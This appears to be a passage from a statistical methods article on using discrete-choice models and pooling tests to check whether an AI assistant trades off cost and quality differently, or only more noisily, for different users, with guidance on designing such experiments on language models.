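For A and B, the scale-adjusted pooled model has tastes of −0.8 and 0.4 and a scale of 0.5 for B. It reproduces both sets of coefficients exactly, so the stage-one statistic is 0 and the stage-two statistic is the original 36.4. The researcher would report that the assistant makes the same trade-off for both users but chooses more erratically for B. In a real experiment, sampling error would raise the stage-one statistic to about 1 on average.

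For A and C, rescaling helps very little. The best-fitting shared tastes are −0.83 for cost and 0.36 for quality, or about 4.39 dollars a point, which is wrong for both users. In menu 1, the model predicts that the assistant picks the better hotel 65% of the time for A and 64% for C, compared with actual figures of 69% and 60%. Of the original 22.3, 21.7 remains in stage one, so the researcher rejects equal tastes and stops there. It would be a mistake to report that the scale for C is 0.93 times the scale for A, because 0.93 is only the multiplier that fits best when the model forces two different trade-offs to be the same.

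With all three users in one test, the stage-one statistic is about 24 on two degrees of freedom, against a threshold of 5.99. The researcher would conclude that at least one user's trade-off differs and would have to compare pairs to find out which. The test also needs enough data. With 100 choices per menu instead of 1,000, the statistic for A and C would be only 2.2 in stage one and less than 0.1 in stage two, so the researcher would find no difference between them in trade-offs or noise.

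### Plotting one group's coefficients against the other's

A simple plot shows what stage one tests. Each coefficient is one point, with its value for the reference group on the horizontal axis and its value for the other group on the vertical axis. If the groups differ only in scale, all the points lie on a straight line through the origin, and the slope is the scale ratio.

For A and B, the cost coefficient is at (−0.8, −0.4) and the quality coefficient is at (0.4, 0.2), both on a line through the origin with slope 0.5. For A and C, cost is at (−0.8, −0.8) and quality is at (0.4, 0.3). The lines from the origin to these two points have slopes of 1 and 0.75, so no single line through the origin passes through both. If several groups are each plotted against the same reference group and differ only in scale, each group's coefficients fall on its own line through the origin.

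Hensher and colleagues recommend the plot for diagnosis but do not regard it as a test, because every point has sampling error. The units of the attributes can also make the plot misleading. Measuring cost in cents instead of dollars divides the cost coefficient by 100 in both groups, which moves its point almost to the origin. The ratio between the two groups' coefficients stays the same, but a departure from the line becomes hard to see.

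The Australian commuting data have this problem. With the survey coefficients on the horizontal axis and those for actual journeys on the vertical axis, cost lies at (−0.55, −0.47), time on public transport at (−0.075, −0.010), and time getting to and from the stop at (−0.029, −0.059). The cost point dominates the plot, and the two time points sit close together near the origin, but the lines from the origin to the time points have slopes of 0.13 and 2.0, compared with 0.86 for cost. The multiplier of 0.475 is a compromise between these ratios, and both time coefficients for the actual journeys are more than two standard errors from the values it predicts. The estimate that the actual journeys were twice as noisy therefore assumes equal tastes, which these figures give good reason to doubt.

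### How the test performs on known and unknown choosers

*Taste or Scale?* (2026) applies the procedure to simulated choices, where the right answer is known. In the simulation, 500 patients and 500 caregivers each choose three times between two cancer treatments and no treatment. The treatments vary in months of life gained, survival rate, side effects and cost. The two groups have the same tastes but different amounts of noise. The test statistic is 7.87 in stage one, which the study reports as not significant, and 134 in stage two, so the procedure correctly concludes that the groups differ only in noise.

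The first result depends on the number of coefficients. If the model had only the four attribute weights, stage one would have three degrees of freedom and a threshold of 7.81, and the test would narrowly reject equal tastes at 7.87. But the model also has a constant, and it allows some weights to vary from person to person, which adds more coefficients. With five degrees of freedom, the threshold is 11.07, so the test does not reject equal tastes.

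Real choosers can differ in values and noise at once. Bradley and Daly used data from about 300 bus commuters in Stockholm, who ranked three sets of nine cards, about service levels, bus stops and vehicles, by placing each set along a metre stick. A ranking of nine cards can be read as eight successive choices: the best of nine, then the best of the remaining eight, and so on. Bradley and Daly treated the eight choices as eight groups to find out whether people rank their favourites more carefully than the cards lower down.

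The scale fell steeply down the ranking, and by the eighth choice it was between 0.19 and 0.24 of its value for the first. Bradley and Daly also simulated rankings by commuters with constant tastes and constant noise, to check whether the method itself produced the fall. The statistics for the two stages are twice the gains in log-likelihood that Bradley and Daly report.

| Cards | Stage one, actual | Stage two, actual | Stage one, simulated | Stage two, simulated |
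|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service levels | 350 | 176 | 30 | 4 |
| Bus stops | 216 | 139 | 22 | 5 |
| Vehicles | 360 | 234 | 44 | 12 |

The 5% thresholds for stage one are 49.8, 41.3 and 58.1, and the threshold for stage two is 14.1. None of the simulated statistics exceeds its threshold, so the procedure raised no false alarm when there was nothing to find. All the actual statistics are far above theirs. (They are somewhat inflated, because each person made eight of the choices in a set and the test treats them as independent.)

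Carelessness towards the bottom of the ranking could explain the falling scale factors, but not most of the difference between ranks. Stage one accounts for about 60% to 67% of the total statistic in each experiment, and rescaling cannot remove that part. Commuters may also have weighed the attributes differently when they sorted out the worst cards, for instance by looking for the one bad feature to avoid.

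Allowing for unequal noise also changed the estimated trade-offs. In the experiment on service levels, having to change buses was about 0.6 times as bad as a 20% rise in fares under the ordinary pooled model, but slightly worse than the fare rise under the scale-adjusted model. The scale-adjusted model gives more weight to the early, more consistent choices, which shifts the average when tastes differ between ranks.

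Hensher and colleagues were more optimistic about rescaling. By 1999, they had counted more than a dozen tests of proportional coefficients across different sources of data, with few serious rejections. They argued that researchers who claim a difference in preferences should first show that unequal noise can't explain it.

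## When does the correction mislead, and are ratios a safer comparison?

The Swait–Louviere procedure can show that unequal noise alone does not explain the difference between two users, but it cannot divide that difference into a part due to noise and a part due to values. It can also reject equal values only because the choice model is wrong. Trade-off ratios avoid the first problem because the noise scale cancels. A wrong choice model can still distort them, and they become unstable when the assistant hardly reacts to price.

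### Only an assumption can fix the scale

A scale ratio is meaningful only if the two groups have some taste in common. Tutz (2019) shows in *Modelling Heterogeneity* that if every coefficient may differ between the groups, separate logit models already fit the choices as well as possible. Adding a scale factor for the second group doesn't improve the fit, because the coefficients can adjust to offset any value it takes. To estimate the scale factor, the researcher has to assume that at least one attribute, the anchor, has the same taste parameter in both groups. The ratio of the anchor's coefficients in the two models is then the scale ratio.

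Suppose the hotels on the menus for users A and C also differ in distance from the city centre, and the coefficient per kilometre is −0.6 for A and −0.3 for C. The tastes we infer from C's coefficients then depend on which anchor we choose.

| | Scale | Taste for cost | Taste for quality | Taste for distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | −0.80 | 0.40 | −0.60 |
| C, if the taste for cost equals A's | 1.00 | −0.80 | 0.30 | −0.30 |
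| C, if the taste for quality equals A's | 0.75 | −1.07 | 0.40 | −0.40 |
| C, if the taste for distance equals A's | 0.50 | −1.60 | 0.60 | −0.60 |

The three rows for C predict the same choices in every menu. But the assistant's weight on quality is smaller for C than for A when cost is the anchor, and 1.5 times as large when distance is the anchor. Only the trade-off ratios are the same in every row for C, with a point of quality and a kilometre each worth 3.75 dollars. For A, they are worth 5 and 7.50 dollars, respectively.

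The same ambiguity affects Allison's study of promotions among biochemists. Allison's coefficient for years in the post was 1.91 for men and 1.41 for women, a ratio of 0.74, while the coefficient for published articles was about half as large for women as for men. If an extra year counted equally for both sexes, the women's scale was 0.74 times the men's, and departments gave a woman about two-thirds as much credit for an article. If articles counted equally, the women's scale was about 0.5 times the men's, and an extra year counted about one and a half times as much for women.

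Allison proposed a correction that estimates the difference in noise together with the coefficients. To test the return to articles, it assumes that all the other coefficients are the same for men and women, so those coefficients jointly act as the anchor. He thought researchers should use the method routinely. Williams (2009) replied in *Using Heterogeneous Choice Models to Compare Logit and Probit Coefficients Across Groups* that it can have serious problems and should not be routine. One danger, shown in the table above, is that if the anchor coefficients really differ between groups, the method treats that difference as noise and misestimates the coefficient under test.

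Williams treats Allison's method as a special case of the heterogeneous choice model, in which the amount of noise can depend on several characteristics instead of only the group. This model also handles ordered outcomes, such as ratings, and lets researchers study the sources of noise. But it still needs an anchor if all tastes may differ.

Tutz suggests using the data to choose the anchor. The researcher first tests which coefficients differ between the groups, drops an interaction that is not significant, and then estimates the scale. For A and C, the cost coefficients are both −0.8, so cost would become the anchor and the estimated scale ratio would be 1. But equal coefficients are not evidence of equal tastes. If the third row of the table were correct, with a scale of 0.75 and a stronger dislike of cost, the strategy would miss both changes because they cancel in the cost coefficient.

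### Equal tastes that are not equal

The test can also accept equal tastes too easily. Davis, Burton and Kragt (2016), in *Discrete choice models*, used a survey in which 318 people chose between packages of measures to offset damage to marine wildlife. They separated the 68 people whose answers looked random from the 250 with clear preferences. The ordinary pooling test decisively rejected equal coefficients for the two groups. The rescaled test estimated the scale of the 68 at about 0.00000002 times that of the others. Its statistic was only 8.34, below the threshold of 9.49, so it accepted equal tastes.

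Any set of tastes fits random choices if the scale is close enough to zero, so the result means that the answers from the 68 held almost no information about their tastes. An extreme scale ratio like this one is a warning sign of this problem.

A simulation by the same researchers is less extreme. Each of two groups made 5,000 choices between options with four attributes. Group A gave the first two attributes a quarter of the weight of the last two, and group B ignored the first two. The stage-one statistic was 0.02, well below the threshold of 7.81. It was this low partly by chance, since the statistic averages about 3 even when tastes are identical. B's choices were so noisy that its coefficients on the first two attributes were compatible both with zero and with a third of A's.

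Davis and colleagues also found that the choice of reference group, which does not affect the fit, can change which results look significant. With A as the reference, the coefficients on the first two attributes were 0.12 and −0.12, both significant, but with B as the reference they were 0.04 and −0.04, and neither was significant. In another simulation, one attribute's coefficient was 5.2 standard errors from zero with the more consistent group as the reference and 1.8 with the noisier one. Changing the reference multiplies each coefficient by an estimated scale ratio, and the error in that estimate makes the product less certain.

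Davis and colleagues take this as a sign that the noisier group may not value these attributes, and they recommend reporting the coefficients for every group. The recommendation is sensible, but the model does not support the inference. In a scale-adjusted pooled model, an attribute that matters to one group must matter to the other. The significance changes only because the standard test of a single coefficient is a Wald test. A likelihood-ratio test gives the same result whichever group is the reference. Testing whether the noisier group values the attribute requires a model fitted to that group alone. *Scale Heterogeneity and Its Implications for Discrete Choice Analysis*, a later article by Davis, Burton and Kragt, lists published papers that overlooked the effect of normalisation.

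### The dispute over random scale

The procedure gives each known group one scale. Other models let the scale vary at random from person to person, and choice researchers disagree about whether such models can separate noise from taste. In the generalised logit of Fiebig, Keane and colleagues (2007), in *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model*, person $n$ has the coefficients

$$\theta_n = \lambda_n\beta + e_n$$

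where $\lambda_n$ is a personal scale and $e_n$ is a personal deviation in taste. They fitted it to ten surveys about medical decisions, mobile phones, pizza delivery, holidays and charge cards. Two statistical criteria that penalise extra parameters preferred a model with random scale in all ten. A third slightly preferred the usual mixed logit, which has random tastes but no separate scale, in the two surveys on charge cards. Random scale helped to describe people who nearly always follow one attribute and people who choose almost at random.

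Hess and Rose, in *Can scale and coefficient heterogeneity be separated in random coefficients models?*, accept that people differ in noise but argue that random coefficients models cannot measure those differences. When some people have a larger scale, all their coefficients are larger, so the coefficients correlate across people. A mixed logit with correlated random coefficients therefore already allows for random scale.

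They demonstrate this with 17,020 Danish choices between routes that differed in travel time and cost. When the tastes followed a normal distribution, adding a random scale raised the log-likelihood by 307 for one extra parameter. This large gain may reflect a more flexible taste distribution rather than unequal noise, because the scale was lognormal, and the product of a lognormal and a normal variable has a more flexible shape than the normal alone. Hess and Rose then made the tastes lognormal, so that the product was lognormal too. With the same number of parameters, a model with correlated tastes and no random scale reached a log-likelihood of −9,326.7, and one with uncorrelated tastes and a random scale reached −9,326.5. These fits are too close to tell from the choices which description is true.

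Hess (2026), in *Willingness-to-pay space and preference space*, reports a related point from Hess and Train (2017). If people's cost coefficients vary independently of what they would pay for each attribute, all their other coefficients rise and fall with the cost coefficient, just as they would under a random scale. So Fiebig and colleagues' model did fit better, but that may be only because its distribution has a better shape.

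Most of this dispute does not affect comparisons between known groups. Hess and Rose say their argument does not apply to models that tie the scale to something the researcher observes, and they cite Swait and Louviere's model as an example. In tests of a language model, the researcher knows which description of the user each prompt contained.

Hess and Rose also warn that variation in taste within a group can look like a difference in scale, and this warning does apply to language models. Suppose a vague description such as "the user is a traveller" leads the assistant to give quality a weight of 0.8 in half of the runs and no weight in the other half, with the usual −0.8 on cost. The average weights are the same as A's. But a single logit model fitted to choices from the two original hotel menus would return about −0.61 for cost and 0.27 for quality, which looks like a noisier version of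 A that values quality slightly less relative to cost.

### When the test rejects for the wrong reason

Occasional random answers can cause a false rejection in a large experiment. In the earlier example, the assistant has A's tastes but answers at random 10% of the time, so a point of quality seems to be worth 4.60 dollars instead of 5. If the researcher compares this condition with A using 1,000 choices for each of the two menus, the stage-one statistic is about 1.6, below the threshold of 3.84. With 10,000 choices per menu, it is about 16, and the test rejects equal tastes even though the tastes are identical.

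Survey researchers face the same problem when respondents ignore the task. *To Pool or Not to Pool* argues that one scale factor per group cannot represent a mixture of attentive and inattentive people. It instead puts inattentive respondents in a separate class and compares only the preferences of those who made real trade-offs. In its data, inattention was a significant problem for estimating average weights, and so for deciding whether to pool.

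A wrong formula for utility can also make identical tastes look different when the groups see different menus, as in the comparison of cheap and expensive cities. Showing both groups the same menus removes nearly all of this error, but some remains if the noise differs between them.

Suppose the assistant has a weight of −0.8 on cost, values the first five extra points of quality at 2.8 units of utility, and values the next five at 0.8. With three menus that mix gaps of five and ten points, a linear model estimates that a point of quality is worth about 7.80 dollars for one user and 7.95 dollars for another with the same tastes and twice the noise. A difference that small would matter only in a very large experiment.

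The pooling test can also falsely reject when the market data contain only a few distinct menus. Helveston, Feit and Michalek (2018) found this in *Pooling Stated and Revealed Preference Data in the Presence of RP Endogeneity* by simulating consumers with known preferences, some buying in a market and some answering a survey. In a real car market, for example, thousands of buyers may choose from the same set of cars. Any unrecorded feature of a car, such as its styling, then affects all those choices in the same way, but the logit model assumes independent errors.

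In the hotel example, suppose two users have A's tastes and A's noise, but their menus contain different hotels. The better hotel in one of the second user's two menus has a charming name that adds 0.4 to its utility, but the researcher doesn't record the name. This user's estimated coefficients are −0.53 for cost and 0.33 for quality, so a point of quality seems to be worth 6.25 dollars. With 1,000 choices per menu, the stage-one statistic is about 11. Asking ten times as often would raise it to about 110, because each new answer reflects the same name. Using more different menus would let the effects of such unrecorded features average out.

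The test can also pass when it should fail. In simulations by Helveston and colleagues, the survey and market coefficients agree if the survey changes people's preferences and unrecorded attributes bias the market coefficients in the same direction by the same amount. Agreement between two groups therefore does not show that either set of coefficients is right.

### Comparing the ratios themselves

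A researcher can skip the scale and compare trade-off ratios directly. The willingness to pay for quality is $w = -\theta_q/\theta_c$. Its standard error usually comes from the delta method, which works out how small errors in the two coefficients carry over to their ratio:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat w) = \frac{1}{\hat\theta_c^2}\left[\operatorname{Var}(\hat\theta_q) + \hat w^2\operatorname{Var}(\hat\theta_c) + 2\hat w\operatorname{Cov}(\hat\theta_q,\hat\theta_c)\right]$$

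With 1,000 choices for each of the two original menus, a point of quality is worth 5 dollars for A with a standard error of 0.20, 5 dollars for B with a standard error of 0.38, and 3.75 dollars for C with a standard error of 0.18. B's noisier choices widen the margin of error but don't change the estimate. The difference between A and C is 4.6 standard errors. Its square, 21.0, is close to the stage-one statistic of 21.7 because with two coefficients both methods test the same hypothesis. The difference between A and B is zero, with a 95% interval of about 84 cents either way. The interval shows how large a difference in values could have gone undetected, which a test statistic does not.

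It is also possible to estimate willingness to pay directly, by writing utility as

$$V_j = \mu\,(w\,\text{quality}_j - \text{cost}_j)$$

where $\mu$ is the cost coefficient with its sign reversed. Choice researchers call this willingness-to-pay space and the usual form preference space, and many papers treat the two as rival models. Hess shows that they are the same model as long as coefficients do not vary at random between people. The log-likelihoods, the estimates of $w$ and the standard errors then agree exactly. The delta method gives the true large-sample standard error, so direct estimation is a convenience and not a gain in accuracy.

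In the new form, $\mu$ multiplies everything in the brackets, and researchers often call it the scale. It is 0.8 for A and 0.4 for B, which matches their scales if their tastes are equal. It is also 0.8 for C, but treating this as proof that C has the same scale as A is a familiar mistake, because it means choosing cost as the anchor without saying so.

Hess distinguishes two ways a user's income could enter the formula. If income multiplies the whole bracket, it changes the scale and cancels from every willingness to pay. If it multiplies only the cost inside the bracket, it changes the user's price sensitivity, and the willingness to pay for every attribute changes by the same percentage. For example, if an assistant became twice as sensitive to price for a student, the dollar values of quality and distance would halve, but their ratio would stay the same. Hess rejects the claim, made in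 the article on the logitr software, that willingness-to-pay space cannot represent such differences between groups.

If price does not enter utility linearly, there is no single willingness to pay. In one of Hess's examples, utility depends on the logarithm of cost. For a trip that costs 10, the marginal value of a minute saved is 0.20. Paying 8.2 more to save 30 minutes would leave the traveller equally well off, whereas multiplying the marginal value by 30 gives only 6. The marginal value also doubles for a trip that costs 20, so two users' ratios are comparable only at the same price.

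A test of one ratio can give a different result from a test of whether all tastes are equal. In *Comparison of Complete Combinatorial and Likelihood Ratio Test* (Ohdoko, 2008), people around Kobe and Yokohama chose between flats that differed in price, air pollution and four other attributes. The scale-adjusted test rejected equal tastes with a statistic of 116.9. Ohdoko then compared only what people would pay for cleaner air, by taking many possible values of that ratio for each city and computing every difference between the two cities' values. The result, which works like a p-value, was 0.34.

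Ohdoko concludes that requiring equal tastes is too strict when a planner wants to apply a single value from one city to another. That is reasonable, though the two results hardly contradict each other. Differences on the other attributes could explain the rejection of equal tastes, and a p-value of 0.34 may reflect imprecise estimates as easily as equal values.

### When price hardly matters

A ratio is unreliable when its denominator may be zero, and the cost coefficient for a big spender may be close to zero. Suppose the assistant chooses for an executive, user D, with coefficients of −0.05 for cost and 0.40 for quality. With 1,000 choices per menu, the standard error of the cost coefficient is 0.053. The estimated value of a point of quality is then 80 dollars, and the delta method gives a standard error of about 80 dollars.

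The difference between A and D is therefore 75 dollars, which is less than one standard error. A researcher who relied on this comparison would report no significant difference, although the assistant clearly trades money for quality at different rates for the two users. The stage-one statistic for the same data is over 200.

The delta method does not give a sensible interval for D either, since its interval runs from about −76 to 236 dollars. The interval of values that a likelihood-ratio test would not reject starts at about 29 dollars and has no upper limit. It also includes large negative values, which correspond to an assistant that slightly prefers to pay more. This interval reflects the data accurately, because we can tell from them that D's price for quality is high but not how high. Hess notes that such likelihood-based intervals do not depend on whether the researcher estimates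 $w$ directly or as a ratio.

Simulation is a popular alternative. The researcher draws thousands of coefficient pairs from their estimated joint distribution, divides one coefficient by the other in each pair, and reports the middle 95% of the ratios. For D, about 17% of the draws would have a positive cost coefficient and hence a negative willingness to pay. A few draws would have a cost coefficient so close to zero that the ratio would be enormous, whether positive or negative, and the average ratio would not converge as the researcher added draws. According to Hess, simulated intervals also depend on which form of the model the researcher draws from, and researchers should not use them for the standard errors of ratios.

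Estimating $w$ directly doesn't help either, because the value of $w$ that reproduces the same choices grows without bound as the cost coefficient approaches zero. Hess warns that a search started with the wrong sign can drift in that direction.

A different denominator solves the problem in this example. Hess points out that any attribute can serve as the unit. If the researcher divides by quality instead, the ratio is the number of quality points the assistant requires before it spends 10 dollars more. This is 2.0 for A (standard error 0.08) and 0.125 for D (standard error 0.12). The difference is now more than 12 standard errors.

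### Comparing what the users receive

Ratios discard the scale by design, but the scale affects the user. Suppose the assistant values a point of quality at 5 dollars for both A and B. In menu 1, the better hotel costs 10 dollars more and its extra quality is worth 20 dollars, so the assistant should choose it. In menu 2, the better hotel costs 20 dollars more and its extra quality is worth only 10 dollars, so the assistant should choose the other hotel. In each menu, the assistant makes the wrong choice 31% of the time for A and 40% for B, and each wrong choice loses the user 10 dollars in value. If a point of quality is in fact worth 5 dollars to both users, B loses about 91 cents more per booking than A in either menu, even though the assistant values quality the same for both.

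This is the argument for comparing predicted probabilities, as *Group comparisons in logit and probit using predicted probabilities* (2009) proposes. A fitted model gives the same probabilities whichever group or attribute serves as the reference, so the researcher needs no anchor. Kuha and Mills defend comparing frequencies for the same reason.

However, each probability applies to one menu, and comparisons of probabilities can reverse when the menu changes. In menu 1, another point of quality for the better hotel raises its probability by 7.9 percentage points for A and 4.7 for B, so quality appears to matter more to the assistant when it chooses for A. If the better hotel already has 10 more points for 10 dollars more, another point adds only 1.3 percentage points for A and 2.6 for B. The assistant's tastes have not changed, but A's probability is already 0.96 and has little room to rise.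 Averages can also hide a difference. Over the two original menus, the assistant picks the better hotel half of the time for both users, so the average doesn't show that it makes more mistakes for B.

Gotthardt and Steglich recommend effects on probabilities for their network models, but they caution that these measures cannot remove differences in scale in every case, and should not. Across data sets, the measures reflect the actual size of an effect in each setting, including the influence of noise there. A gap in probabilities between two users therefore describes a difference in the service they receive on a given set of menus. Comparing the ratios shows whether the assistant also values things differently for them.

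## How should the test be designed and run on a language model?

A researcher can prevent most of the errors that spoil a pooling test before sending the first query, because the researcher controls almost everything except the model itself. A plan written in advance should name the trade-off ratio that matters most, the users to compare and the smallest difference worth reporting. Such a plan matters even more than in a survey of people, because a language model will answer another thousand menus for very little money, and a researcher without a plan can keep adding users until one of them looks different.

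### Change only the user

Every user condition should present the same menus in the same words, so that errors in the utility formula affect all users almost equally. The measured scale also depends on the menus. When Buchanan and Foster replaced their selected menus with random ones from the same grid of portfolios, $\kappa$ rose by 7% to 47% in all seven open-weight models, while risk aversion changed by at most 12%. Two users could therefore differ in scale only because they saw different menus.

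The model version must stay fixed too. A version name that ends in "latest" is risky, because the provider can point it at a new model during the experiment. Queries for different users should be mixed in random order so that a change at the provider affects all users equally, and each query should run in a new session so that no answer influences the next.

*Who Gets Named* (Żatuchin, 2026) studied how often chatbots recommend a particular estate agent, car dealer or insurance broker. Żatuchin had to repeat the first 600 queries to OpenAI because they went through an interface that did not support the web search the study required. If those had been the queries for one user, the fault would have looked like a difference between users.

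The temperature should be the same for all users, and usually not zero. At temperature zero, the assistant gives the same answer whether it would otherwise pick the harbour room 55% or 95% of the time, so a researcher can't tell how close the decision was. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives an example in which lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 triples the variance between questions, which asking each question more often cannot reduce. A researcher who wants to describe a product that runs at temperature zero still has to test it at that temperature.

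The researcher should treat replies that pick neither option as missing and report how common they are for each user. If the assistant declines the harder menus more often for one user than for another, the remaining choices for the two users no longer come from the same menus.

### Choose menus that reveal both the ratio and the scale

At least two attributes have to vary independently. Buchanan and Foster combined 17 expected returns with 10 standard deviations into 170 portfolios, which can form 14,365 pairs. For the estimates, they removed pairs in which one portfolio was better on both attributes, because such pairs involve no trade-off. An algorithm then chose 680 menus one at a time, each time adding the one that most increased the determinant of the information matrix. With two attributes, this determinant is large when the gaps in both attributes vary widely across menus and do not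 rise and fall together.

The information in a sampled choice also depends on how close the decision is. For equal attribute gaps, it is proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of choosing the first option. This product is 0.25 when $p$ is 0.5 and about 0.01 when $p$ is 0.99, so one answer to the first menu gives about as much information as 25 answers to the second.

However, evenly balanced menus alone are not enough, as an example with three menus for the earlier users A, B and C shows. A point of quality is worth $5 in the assistant's choices for A and B and $3.75 in its choices for C, and its choices for B are noisier.

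| What the better hotel offers | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 more points for 10 dollars more | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 8 more points for 40 dollars more | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| 8 more points for 10 dollars more | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.83 |

In the first two menus, each point costs 5 dollars, so the assistant is indifferent for A and B. The second distinguishes C from A much better because its gaps are four times as large. Neither can show that B's choices are noisier, because noise doesn't change a probability of one half, but the third menu can. For A, menus with a probability of about 0.92 or 0.08 are the most informative about the scale. A good set therefore includes menus near indifference with large gaps, to measure the trade-off ratio, and menus on which the assistant chooses one option about nine times in ten, to measure the scale.

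The researcher doesn't know in advance where these menus lie, so Buchanan and Foster's design appendix recommends a broad, balanced first wave to find the approximate weights, then a second wave with more repetitions near the estimated point of indifference. When comparing users, the researcher should base the second wave on all users' first-wave results and show every user the same new menus. Buchanan and Foster used only a common first wave with equal repetitions, which is less efficient but keeps models comparable.

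### Show both orders and give each user a position constant

Each menu should appear twice, with the options in opposite orders. Suppose the better hotel is always listed first, and the assistant has A's tastes but also a position bias that adds 0.3 to the first hotel's utility. The utility difference rises from 0.8 to 1.1 in menu 1 and from −0.8 to −0.5 in menu 2. Solving for the coefficients gives −0.70 for cost and 0.45 for quality, so a point of quality seems to be worth $6.43 instead of $5. If the assistant has this bias for only one user, the researcher will see a difference in values that does not exist.

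When both orders are used and the model includes a position constant, the estimates return to −0.8 and 0.4. As in the earlier tests, each user should have a separate constant. If the coefficients for position, cost and quality are 0.1, −0.8 and 0.4 for one user and 0.5, −0.8 and 0.4 for another, no single multiplier turns the first set into the second. A stage-one test that counts the constant among the tastes will then reject the hypothesis of equal tastes, even though the assistant weighs cost and quality identically for both users. The researcher can still test whether the constants differ and report any difference as one in position bias.

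The constant captures only each user's average bias. When Buchanan and Foster sorted menus into thirds by difficulty, the average bias differed by 0.90 between thirds for Gemma 2 9B, but only by 0.07 for Llama 3.1 70B. With access to the scores, the researcher can remove even a bias that varies between menus:

$$\Delta z = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\Delta u - \Delta u^{\text{swapped}}\right)$$

Here $\Delta u$ is the score for A minus the score for B, and $\Delta u^{\text{swapped}}$ is the same gap after the options are swapped. Subtracting the second gap from the first cancels the bias, which has the same sign in both, and keeps the difference in utility, which changes sign.

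A strong bias can make sampled answers useless. Reusens and colleagues could not fit a logit model to the choices of their smaller language models because of order bias. If a model always answers A, its choices contain no information about its tastes, though its scores still may.

### Count menus, not answers

The chi-squared threshold assumes that answers are independent, but repeated answers to the same menu share any error in the utility formula for that menu, such as missing the appeal of the charming hotel name in the earlier example.

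The design effect measures how much this dependence inflates the variance of an estimate. With $m$ answers per menu and a correlation $\rho$ between them, it is

$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

With 20 answers per menu and a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 4.8. Two thousand answers to 100 menus carry about as much information as 417 independent answers, and the true standard errors are 2.2 times as large as those the software reports. If the misfit is unrelated between two users, the likelihood-ratio statistic is also about 4.8 times too large. A test with one degree of freedom and a nominal 5% level would then give a false alarm about 37% of the time.

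Żatuchin's study had 20 answers per prompt and a correlation of 0.258 between answers to the same prompt. This gives a design effect of 5.90, so its 2,400 answers were equivalent to about 407 independent ones. On nine pairs of translated prompts, the chatbots named a person in 36.7% of answers in English and 15.6% in the local language. The p-value for this difference would be about 0.000005 if the 360 answers were independent, but it was 0.074 after correction for clustering.

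More answers per menu soon stop helping, because the effective number of answers from one menu cannot exceed $1/\rho$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between answers to the same menu. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), models rated each item of a test set ten times. The correlation between ratings of the same item was between 0.50 and 0.93, so the ten ratings were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. With a correlation of 0.2, a thousand answers are equivalent to 208 independent answers if they come from 50 menus and 833 if they come from 500. A researcher with a fixed budget should therefore add menus before adding repetitions.

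These published correlations are probably too high for a choice experiment. They describe raw answers, which agree partly because some prompts or items tend to get a particular answer. In a choice model, the attributes explain much of that agreement, and only the correlation in the unexplained part matters.

Using the same menus for every user also changes the calculation. If the charming name attracts the assistant equally for A and B, it distorts both sets of coefficients in the same way and largely cancels when the researcher subtracts one from the other. Let $\rho_c$ be the correlation between unexplained parts of answers to the same menu for different users. When the users have similar scales, the design effect for the difference between them is approximately

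$$1 + (m-1)\rho - m\rho_c$$

With $m = 20$ and $\rho = 0.2$, this is 4.8 if the misfit is unrelated between users, 2.8 if $\rho_c$ is 0.1, and 0.8 if all of the misfit is shared. In the last case, the ordinary threshold is slightly too strict, and dividing the statistic by 4.8 would hide real differences. Miller recommends analysing paired differences for the same reason when two models answer the same questions. With a correlation of 0.5 between their scores and no sampling noise, his formula halves the variance of the difference. (His worked example says that it falls by a third, which is a slip.)

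Resampling by menu takes both kinds of correlation into account without estimating either of them:

1. From the list of menus, draw the same number of menus at random with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. For each menu drawn, take all its answers, in both orders and for every user.
3. Fit the separate models to this sample and calculate the difference in trade-off ratios between users.
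4. Repeat about 2,000 times. The standard deviation of the differences is the standard error, and the middle 95% of them form a confidence interval.

For a joint test, the researcher calculates a Wald statistic from all the differences in ratios and their covariance across the samples. This test has the same $(K-1)(G-1)$ degrees of freedom as stage one and can replace it. If the assistant hardly reacts to price for one user, the ratios need a different denominator, as they did for user D.

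The method needs enough menus. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, treats about 50 clusters as the minimum, following the econometricians Cameron and Miller. With 11 to 20 clusters, tests at a nominal 5% level give false alarms 8% to 12% of the time.

### When the choices are too consistent to fit

When the attributes predict every choice, the coefficients have no finite estimate, a problem called perfect separation. The software may not report this and may instead return large coefficients with even larger standard errors, and a scale ratio calculated from them is meaningless.

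The first remedy is to write new menus. If the assistant accepts the harbour view at every surcharge up to 40 dollars, the new menus should include larger surcharges, until it starts to refuse. If it accepts every surcharge up to 55 dollars and refuses every one from 65 dollars up, the new menus should include smaller steps between 55 and 65 dollars. At a temperature above zero, the new menus should reveal a range of surcharges that the assistant sometimes accepts and sometimes refuses.

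At temperature zero there may be no such range, but the switching point still measures the trade-off. Suppose the assistant switches between 55 and 65 dollars for one user and between 45 and 50 dollars for another. It then gives up more money for the view when choosing for the first user, whatever the scale. The researcher should confirm this with other pairs of hotels, because an unrecorded feature could have shifted the switching point in any one pair.

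Reading the scores avoids the problem because a linear regression on score gaps has a solution even when every choice goes the same way. It also removes sampling noise. In an example from Miller with questions of evenly spread difficulty, using the probability of the answer token instead of one sampled answer reduces the variance by two thirds, the most that any number of repeated answers could achieve. Buchanan and Foster could get these probabilities from Google's interface, but not from Anthropic's or OpenAI's. The method also requires a model that answers without first writing out its reasoning.

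Penalised estimation is the usual fallback when a researcher has only the choices. It subtracts from the log-likelihood a penalty that grows as the coefficients become extreme, so a maximum always exists. When there is only one probability to estimate, a common version called Firth's method adds half a choice to each option. If the assistant picks the harbour room 20 times out of 20, the estimated log-odds are $\ln(20.5/0.5)$, or 3.7, and if it does so 200 times out of 200, they are 6.0. The estimate therefore depends on how many times the researcher asked, even if the assistant behaved identically. Penalised coefficients are useful for checking signs and for rough trade-off ratios, but a scale ratio between two separated data sets mostly reflects the penalty.

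### Compare the identity with facts that should not matter

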